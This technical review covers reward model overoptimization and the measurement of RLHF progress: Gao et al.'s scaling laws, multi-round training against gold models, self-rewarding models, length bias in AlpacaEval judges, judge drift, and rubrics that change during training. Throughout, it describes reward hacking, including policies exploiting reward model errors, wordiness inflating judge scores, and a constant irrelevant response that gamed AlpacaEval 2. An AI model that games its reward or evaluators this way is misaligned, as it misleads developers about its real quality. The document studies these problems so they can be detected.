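In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against those reward models. Most experiments used no KL penalty.

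To compare the reward models, Gao and colleagues first shifted each one's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0. Because the gold model's labels contained no mistakes, they didn't determine the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each reward model's scores by the factor that best reproduced the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. They made both corrections after the experiments, so neither affected training.

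As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team found that this curve fitted the PPO runs:

gold score = d × (α − β log d).

Here β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset the gains. It shrank as reward models got larger, while α stayed about the same. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the formula d × (α − βd) fitted better. More labels also raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

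### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used the PPO formula to predict what iterated RLHF would achieve. Suppose a team covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers d/k and gains

(d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)].

Multiplying by k gives the total:

d × (α − β log d) + βd log k.

The first term is the result of a single round, so retraining adds βd log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10 (a KL divergence of 100), the gold score is 3.1 after one round, 5.2 after two, 6.4 after three and 7.3 after four. Each extra round adds less than the one before, and the gain from retraining grows with d, the distance the policy moves.

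The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that four rounds of 2.5 take the policy to 10. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their training runs without a penalty, in which the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The formula can't hold for every number of rounds, since log k grows without limit. It is also least trustworthy for the very short rounds that a large k requires, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance, which they left for others to find.

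If the best-of-n formula held in every round instead, the total would be d × (α − βd/k), and retraining would add βd² × (1 − 1/k). That gain has a ceiling, and four rounds would already achieve three quarters of it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula and a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, to results from policies trained with direct preference optimization and similar methods. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the two curves had about the same error. Curves that fit a single round equally well can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether further rounds are worth running.

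### Four rounds with a fixed gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the multi-round experiment in 2025. Their policy and reward models came from the open Pythia family. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It came from a simulation toolkit that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *AlpacaFarm*.

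In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preferences. The team then trained a new reward model from the same base model, with a new random output layer, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, both the trained reward model and the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions. The team ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four. For each seed, the four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, and scoring with the gold model took another 18.

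In round 1, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it declined much less at the same KL divergence. With all the preference data pooled and the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round, the gap between the trained reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. The policies also reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Improvements began to level off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration.

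When a newer reward model overrates its policy less than the earlier one did, the same-round score can fall even though true quality has risen. Suppose, with both scores on one scale, that the round-1 policy gets 2.0 from its own reward model and 0.5 from the gold model, while the round-4 policy gets 1.6 and 1.2. The same-round score has dropped by 0.4, although true quality has risen by 0.7. A team without a gold model would see only the drop in the same-round score.

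### Old data, old reward models and old policies

Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways of using the preference data from successive rounds: pooling all of it, using only the newest batch, and sampling equally from every batch so that the total stayed constant. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Ensuring that the sample covered every instruction exactly once made little difference.

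By round 4, however, the pooled reward model had learned from four times as much data as the others. Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the extra data. The equal-sized samples support this, since mixing old and new batches without increasing the total did only slightly better than using the newest batch. Fresh responses also help without extra data. The reward models that used only the newest batch had no more data in round 4 than in round 1, yet their policies avoided the collapse. The experiment lacks a control with a single round of 4,000 comparisons of the fine-tuned model's responses, which would show how much of the total improvement a team could get from more labels without iterating. The first round may also have been unusually easy to overoptimize, because 1,000 comparisons is below the level at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn much.

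Combining successive reward models worked less well than pooling data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the latest version alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling by round 4. But if the team combines raw scores, the version with the largest unit has the most influence on the average, and a version with a low zero point can determine the minimum for almost every response.

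The choice of starting policy mattered most. Policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model in every round were the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round's result began far from the fine-tuned model and were often already overoptimized. They overoptimized again in round 2, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much optimization. They also tried starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. Average results then improved steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

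Continuing to train the last policy doesn't always fail. Ackermann and colleagues did so each time they reweighted the old labels and retrained the reward model. In a single run, the win rate rose from 72% after three stages to 74% after four and 75% after five. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, while Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. The rewards have different units, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but a weight 500 times as large probably kept each stage from overoptimizing as much. A team that continues from its last policy should therefore check for overoptimization before the next round begins.

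### Distance between reward distributions

A trained reward model and the gold model can agree on average scores but disagree on the highest ones, and training pushes the policy towards the responses with the highest scores. Suppose the gold model gives half of a policy's responses a score of 1 and the other half −1, while a trained reward model gives a tenth of them 3 and the rest −0.33. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but only the trained model scores a small group far above the rest. Further training will make the responses in that group more common, whether or not they are good.

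To detect such differences, Wolf and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions. They first standardized each reward model's scores, which removes an overall shift or change of unit. They then measured the similarity of any two scores u and v with a function that equals 1 when the scores are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart:

s(u, v) = e^(−(u − v)² / 2h²),

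where h sets how quickly similarity fades. If g and g′ are two scores from the gold model, and t and t′ are two from the trained reward model, then

MMD² = average s(g, g′) + average s(t, t′) − 2 × average s(g, t).

If the two distributions are the same, a gold score is on average as similar to a trained model's score as to another gold score, and the MMD is 0. In the example above, with h = 1, the three averages are 0.57, 0.82 and 0.55, so MMD² is 0.28. Comparing means and standard deviations would show no difference.

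In each of the four rounds, the MMD between the trained and gold scores first fell, as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose again at high KL divergences. The rise was fastest in the first round, but even the later reward models became less reliable once the policy had moved far enough.

A low MMD doesn't prove that two reward models agree about individual responses. Consider three responses to one prompt.

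| Response | Gold model | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1.22 | 1.22 |

Each column contains the same three numbers, so the distributions are identical and the distance between them is 0. But the rankings are opposite, and a policy trained against this reward model would learn to produce C, the worst response. The MMD does not reflect this because it is computed without matching the scores by response. In a simulation both models score the same responses, so the experimenters can also count how often the models rank a pair of responses in the same order, and check the gold scores of the responses that the trained model ranks highest.

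In a milder example from the results on data pooling, reward models trained on only the newest batch had a consistently low MMD in round 4, but their policies scored lower on the gold model than policies from reward models trained on pooled data.

### How well the 2022 prediction holds up

Some of the 2025 results agree with Gao and colleagues' formula. Later rounds produced better policies, though with diminishing gains, and retraining helped most at high KL divergences, where the first round had collapsed. But the diminishing gains are weak evidence for the formula, because they also fit other explanations.

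One such explanation is that the dataset grew. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), with no retraining between rounds. Wolf and colleagues' pooled dataset grew by 1,000 instructions a round, so M was about 1,000 × k. The table shows what each explanation implies for the later gains.

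| Explanation | Round 3's gain, relative to round 2's | Round 4's gain, relative to round 2's |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter rounds, with the PPO formula | 58% | 42% |
| Shorter rounds, with the best-of-n formula | 33% | 17% |
| More data, with no benefit from retraining | 56% | 39% |

The first and last rows are almost the same, so a team can't tell from the shape of the gains whether they came from dividing up the distance or from collecting more labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training policies, and they used 300 comparisons for each prompt, so their curve is only a rough guide to Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

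The 2025 experiment also doesn't meet the formula's assumptions. In the most successful configuration, the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round, so the distances did not accumulate. Where the policy continued from the previous round, each round ran long enough to overoptimize instead of covering a small part of a fixed distance. The reward models also became more robust over time, which suggests that β fell. A proper test would fix the total distance and the total number of labels, then compare one, two and four rounds.

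Ackermann and colleagues came closest to such a test when they varied how often they retrained the reward model. Retraining after every 100,000 training responses did better than retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000, whereas the formula suggests that more frequent retraining should give a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. They suspect that PPO's estimate of expected reward, which they reset each time, was too inaccurate at the start of every stage. Since they collected no new labels, the result doesn't refute the prediction for ordinary iterated RLHF, but it does show a drawback of switching reward models that the formula leaves out.

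### What carries over to real projects

A gold model is still a learned model, with preferences that may differ from people's. For example, the crowdworkers who labelled data for AlpacaFarm tended to prefer longer responses, and a reward model trained on their choices probably does too. A simulated policy's gold score could therefore rise as its responses became needlessly long. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out errors that come from the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. Their gold and trained models were all versions of GPT-3, so the trained models may have been more reliable than a model of real people's preferences would be.

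Gold models are also more consistent than labellers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this by reversing 25% of the labels at random in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the single-round study whose set-up Wolf and colleagues largely followed. Random reversal imitates how often people disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on, because every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. In some runs, Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which makes mistakes rarer when one response is clearly better.

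Inconsistency in the labels can change the conclusions of an experiment. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on labels from people, from a varied pool of simulated annotators with random errors, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. Overoptimization appeared with the first two but not with GPT-4, although GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. Someone relying on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that it was safe to optimize for much longer.

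None of these simulations changes the gold model's standards between rounds, although labellers' standards can change in real projects. They therefore show how well retraining works under favourable conditions. Experimenters could simulate a change in standards by switching to a second gold model for labelling halfway through, while still scoring every policy with the first.

The models are also small. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that policy size matters little, but they tested only two sizes. Reward-model size clearly matters, since results were better with 160 million parameters. The KL divergence limit of about 200 and the plateau after three rounds will probably not apply unchanged to a larger system.

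Comparisons between methods seem to transfer from simulation better than scores do. Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking of eleven models in their simulation with the ranking by human judges. They trained some of the models themselves, using simulated labels for the first ranking and human labels for the second. The rank correlation was 0.98. But when people judged a PPO policy trained on simulated labels, it beat OpenAI's Davinci003 only 43% of the time, about the same as the fine-tuned model it started from. A PPO policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time.

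## Self-rewarding models and AlpacaEval: progress measured by a fixed AI judge

In a simulation, one gold model can score every round. In self-rewarding training, however, the policy grades its own responses, so every update to the policy also changes the reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained three successive models and measured their progress with outside judges. Their main measure was AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with a fixed set of baseline responses.

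### Three models that graded themselves

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading a response out of 5. This gave the first model. Each later model came from the same loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The current model grades each response three times, and the team averages the grades.
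4. The responses with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair, unless their grades are equal.
5. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produces the next model.

The first model's grades supplied 3,964 pairs for training the second, and the second model's grades supplied 6,942 for training the third.

Training uses the grades only to rank responses to the same prompt, so a generous grader and a harsh one produce the same pairs if they agree on the ranking. But the grades have the same flaw as any same-round score when used to track progress. Although the grading instructions stay the same (one point for relevance, another for covering much of the question, and so on), a different model applies them each round.

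*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, uses a simpler reward that makes the difficulty easy to see. The reward for a response is log π(y|x), the logarithm of the probability the current policy assigns to it. A policy that splits evenly between two answers has an average reward of −0.69. A policy that always gives the same answer averages 0, the maximum, even if the answer is wrong.

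Yuan and colleagues therefore relied on measurements from outside the loop.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
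| Average response length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Scores from AI judges rose, while accuracy on the two tests with answer keys fell slightly. The team had expected little change on such tests because its training prompts had little to do with them. The models also seem to have become better judges, but the human rankings behind that row are of responses written by people, so they don't show how well the third model grades its own much longer responses.

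GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 prompts, with each pair of responses presented in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie. The second model beat the first 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and the third beat the second 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. Against a baseline fine-tuned only to follow instructions, which was about level with the first model, the third won 62.5% and lost 9.8%. Counting each tie as half a win, that is a 76% win rate, whereas multiplying the odds from the two earlier comparisons would predict 84%.

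Later models also had larger leads over the baseline in the human evaluation. Three of the paper's authors compared each model with the baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which had written which response. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The raters might also have recognized the third model by the length of its responses.

The increase in length is the main reason to doubt the size of these gains, but *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) shows that self-rewarding can raise the score without longer responses, at least with one model and one judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through four iterations of self-rewarding with a control on length during training. Its responses averaged close to 2,000 characters throughout, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate still rose from 27.1% to 35.4%. When the model also learned from comparisons of its own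 judgments, the win rate rose from 27.6% to 39.5%.

### Two versions of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts. For each one, the judge compares a response from the model under test with one from the baseline, presented in random order. A model's score is the judge's average preference for it over all the prompts. According to the benchmark's documentation, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, a run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes, so a team can afford to test every checkpoint.

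The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's own responses beat that baseline 95.3% of the time, which left little room to measure anything better. In January 2024, version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, changed the prompt, and replaced the judge's choice of a winner with a probability. Switching to probabilities can change a score by itself. If the judge gives a model's response a 60% chance of being better on every prompt, the win rate is 100% when the judge has to choose and 60% when its probabilities are averaged.

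Four models that appear on both leaderboards show why the two sets of numbers can't be joined.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| Guanaco 65B | 71.8% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| Davinci001 | 15.2% | 2.8% | 1.8 |

If only the baseline had changed and the Bradley-Terry model held, every model's log-odds would have fallen by the same amount. The drops ranged from 1.8 to 4.2, so no single correction converts one version's scores into the other's. A team that switched versions between rounds would have to re-evaluate its old policies with version 2.

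The evidence that the judge agreed with people dates from the early versions. On about 650 prompts, version 1's judge matched the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, while a single annotator matched the others 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response scored 62.2%, nearly as high as a single annotator, so this result is only limited support. Rankings of whole models gave stronger support, with a correlation of 0.94 between the AI judge's win rates and people's across 22 models.

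### Controlling for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model could gain from wordiness alone by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4% without any training, nearly as large an increase as two rounds of self-rewarding had produced.

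Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the baseline b and a prompt x, the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's response are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other, and γ_x measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero, converts the remaining log-odds to a probability for each prompt and averages the results.

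Suppose a model's general advantage is −0.5, φ is 0.8, its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the prompt term is zero. The log-odds are −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.11, which gives a 53% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 38%.

The regression fits each model separately and reuses the same prompt difficulties, so adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores. A team could therefore add a point to its progress chart each round without redrawing the earlier ones, which it would have to do if it rescored everything with a new reward model.

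The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the order of models. A best-of-16 version of Snorkel-Mistral, an open model trained on preferences, had scored 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for GPT-4's June 2023 version. After the correction, they scored 30.0% and 30.2%, respectively. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

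Length control can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters and left intact only those that compared well with the baseline. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2%. Length control can also understate real improvement. If a policy's responses become longer because they cover points they used to miss, the length term may absorb part of the gain.

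A high length-controlled score doesn't guarantee concise responses either. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert describes PPO-trained models that scored highly on the length-controlled benchmark but were still "extremely yappy".

### How a frozen judge can mislead

A judge's bias can create false progress even if it never changes. Suppose the log-odds of a judge's verdict equal the true difference in quality plus b times the difference in some irrelevant feature, such as the number of lists. The bias affects two policies equally against the same baseline if they use the feature equally, but if training changes how often a policy uses it, the bias changes that policy's score. With b = 0.5, a policy that starts at a 50% win rate and adds one unit of the feature rises to 62% without getting any better.

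This can happen even if the policy never trains against the frozen judge, as long as its reward shares the judge's bias. AI judges often learn from similar data, so they can share biases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI feedback passes on the supervising model's blind spots as well as its knowledge. A self-rewarding model that favours long responses will therefore seem to improve when GPT-4, which also favours them, compares its successive versions.

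Judges may also favour responses like their own. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same leaderboard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline each time.

| Judge | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 43.3% |
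| Mistral Large | 28.9% | 34.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

Claude gave itself a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, and gave the other three models lower ones. Mistral Large also scored itself leniently, but it did the same for every other model. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so self-preference was smaller than the differences between these models. But successive rounds of one policy usually differ much less than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 do, and a policy that learns from one judge's verdicts may gradually resemble that judge.

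A frozen judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of answers to difficult mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on pairs from newer models that solved 42–50%. Across nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer models' answers. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The problems had known solutions, so changing human standards can't explain the drop.

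If the judge picks at random when it can't distinguish two responses, the measured win rate moves towards 50%. Suppose a policy truly beats the baseline 80% of the time and the judge can distinguish the responses on 70% of prompts. The measured win rate is then 71%. In the next round, the policy truly wins 88% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge can distinguish the responses on only half the prompts, so the measured win rate falls to 69%.

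Repeated use also makes a frozen judge's scores less reliable, because a team that tries many settings and keeps the highest score selects partly for the judge's errors. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing checkpoints with Claude 2 on a validation set of 253 prompts and reporting results judged by GPT-4. A team can exploit a judge's errors even without seeing the test prompts. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that one constant response, irrelevant to every prompt and written without access to the benchmark's prompts, had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

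### When the judge changes

Most teams reach a commercial judge over the internet, so its owner decides how long it stays available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval 2 relies on. A user confirms in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model is no longer available. Anyone can still reuse the saved baseline responses and old verdicts, but can't get new verdicts from the same judge through OpenAI. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, still lists the model as the toolkit's default judge.

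AlpacaEval had probably lost much of its importance by then. LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0* page, which tracks published results, lists scores for only four models, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* calls Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena better maintained. Both pages are undated and on commercial sites, so they are weak evidence of how many people still use AlpacaEval.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges on four sets of human or expert judgments. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points between consecutive releases, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. But equally accurate judges can still produce different win rates. Suppose the new policy's response is better in 60 pairs out of 100, and two judges each get 15 pairs wrong. If one judge's errors all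 favour the new policy, that policy's measured win rate is 75%. If the other judge's errors all favour the old policy, it is 45%. A team replacing a judge should therefore compare how the two judges score its own policies, as well as how accurate they are on a public test.

Newer judges still have some of the old biases. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading response pairs, swapping the order of the responses changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge Yang and colleagues tested and 12–15% of verdicts from the MiniMax releases. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

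A judge's instructions matter as much as its version. Yuan and colleagues compared two five-point grading prompts on the same model, which agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with the prompt they chose and 26.6% with the other. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes smaller, natural-looking changes to a judge's criteria that left its benchmark results intact but reduced its accuracy in a particular domain by up to 27.9%. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* also found that small edits to a judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions.

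These changes can happen without the team noticing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge rescore an anchor set at regular intervals and comparing its scores with saved human scores. The policy can't affect the anchor set, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

The difficulty is deciding when the gap has changed enough. A standard test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm far more than 5% of the time if the team repeats it after every new score. In Li's experiments, it did so in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li replaces it with a running bet that the judge has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1. After each score, the stake is multiplied by

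1 + λ × (original average gap − new gap),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. A second bet with the sign reversed covers changes in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The team can therefore check after every score without adding false alarms.

Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of evaluations. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. When the judge instead received stricter instructions, which made the system appear to get worse, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a summarization dataset, where the stricter instructions had a larger effect, it did so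 in all 240. A team training a policy should include responses from recent rounds in the anchor set, since a new judge might differ from the old one only in how it scores the policy's newest behaviors.

### Pinned judges, several judges and recalibration

A team can avoid losing its judge when a provider retires the model by running an open-weight judge on its own computers and saving the weights, prompt, sampling settings and software. AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI includes a Llama 3 70B judge that matched the human majority 67.5% of the time, close to the 69.2% of version 1's GPT-4 judge, for $0.40 per thousand comparisons instead of $13.60. But saving the judge also preserves its bias toward longer responses. When one response was clearly longer, the Llama judge preferred it 79% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4, and the documentation recommends judges that do so less than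 70% of the time.

Using judges from different companies makes it less likely that one model's quirks decide the result. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research-integrity norms, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. They agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses that both judged successfully. Agreement was lower, at 92.4%, on prompts that disguised what they were asking for. Because both models could be wrong in the same way, three people also judged 1,000 of the responses. Their agreement with the AI judges was also lowest on the disguised prompts.

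Asking one judge several times helps much less. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the average of the votes is about as precise as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. Yang and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.7 for repeated votes from a MiniMax judge, which makes five votes about as precise as 1.3 independent ones. Combining votes from different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, at least when all the judges had the same prompt.

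The third option is to recalibrate the judge with human labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how little adjustment this can take. Its judge estimates the probability p that an answer is correct. The experimenters then used 1,024 labelled answers from four other models to fit two numbers, a and b, in

calibrated probability = σ(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b).

The fitted values were 1.04 and −0.56, so an estimate of 50% became 36%. The experimenters then froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps. The judge's calibration error on the policy's answers stayed low as the policy changed, at 0.074. The same underlying model, calibrated in the same way but read through its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141.

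The judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. For tracking progress, this steadiness matters even more, because the error mostly cancels when a team subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's.

The calibration didn't carry over to harder problems. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge estimated 28% accuracy on average, but the true accuracy was 17%. If a team switched from the ordinary problems to the hard ones between rounds, the judge's error would go from about 5 points too low to 11 points too high, which would hide most of a 16-point fall in accuracy. The experimenters suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled hard answers. On programming tasks, a hundred new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

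All training used mathematics problems with answer keys, with one run per reward. On open-ended tasks, a team would have to recalibrate against human preferences, which are noisier and can change. Recalibration also creates a new version of the judge, but a team that saves the raw estimates can recompute every earlier policy's score with the new values of a and b, without running the judge again.

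## Rubrics and reward models that change during training

In self-rewarding training, the grader changes from one model to the next, but its instructions stay the same. Some newer systems change the instructions too, as often as every few training steps. They score open-ended responses with a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies. As in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, a single run's reward curve then combines scores from many versions of the reward. The curve may stay flat while the policy improves because the rubric has become stricter, or it may rise only because the rubric has become easier.

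### Why developers revise rubrics during a run

Most of these systems train with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion gives no training signal once every response meets it. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a writing model trained for 120 steps against rubrics written in advance for each prompt. With a checklist, every response got the same score on 19% of prompts at the start and 53% at the end. With graded scores, the share fell from 50% to 34%, so the form of scoring matters as well as the criteria.

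A fixed rubric can also miss behaviour that appears only later in training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, therefore updates its criteria as the policy finds new evidence. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method that keeps adding criteria to a pool.

*MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards the criteria that the policy fails most often. If a policy meets one group of criteria 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, its average reward with equal weights is 0.65. If the harder group then gets 70% of the weight, the same policy's reward falls to 0.55. If the policy improves to 95% and 55%, its reward under the new weights is 0.67, close to the original 0.65, although equal weights would give 0.75.

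*AMARIS* (2026) uses one set of criteria that stays fixed and another that adapts. It also caps the total reward, but the difficulty of reaching that cap can still change. A team could log scores on the fixed criteria separately to get a comparable curve, but the policy also trains against those criteria and may learn to exploit them.

### One answer under three rubrics

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, show how their system, RACE, changed its rubric for one problem, which asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Consider this answer:

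*Let the sides be x and y, so 2x + 2y = 48 and x + y = 24. The area xy is at most [(x + y) / 2]² = 144, and it reaches 144 only when x = y = 12, so the best rectangle is a square. The answer is 144.*

RACE's judge gives one overall score, but for simplicity suppose that each criterion counts equally and the answer either meets it or doesn't.

| Training step | Criteria the answer meets | Criterion it misses | Score |
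|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Correct value, perimeter relation, suitable method, reason for the square, clarity | None | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| 350 | Perimeter and area equations, valid argument for the maximum, 144 with justification | Substituting y = 24 − x to get 24x − x² | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 700 | Perimeter and area equations, maximization, reason for the square, clear progression | Giving the area in square units | 4/5 = 0.80 |

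A policy that always gave this answer would seem to get worse and then partly recover. The score drops at step 350 because the rubric asks for one particular method and the answer uses another that is just as good, not because the rubric sets a higher standard of mathematics.

RACE's training statistics are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of prompts on which all eight responses scored at least 0.8 stayed between 74% and 76% from step 50 to step 700. Meanwhile, on 100 fixed prompts, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%. The policy may have improved just enough to keep up with more demanding rubrics, or the rubrics may have become more specific without becoming harder. Scoring the same saved responses with the rubrics from all three steps, as in a cross-score table, would help distinguish these explanations.

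### A reward system that changes every five steps

EvoRS comes close to doing this during training. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on writing or roleplay. Every five steps, an AI agent examines recent responses and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or how the system combines scores. The current and proposed versions then score the same recent responses. The system adopts a proposal only if it fixes the problem the agent found without losing useful distinctions between responses.

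At step 15 of one writing run, the system added a penalty for faults such as leftover template text:

reward = base score × guard, where the guard is at most 1.

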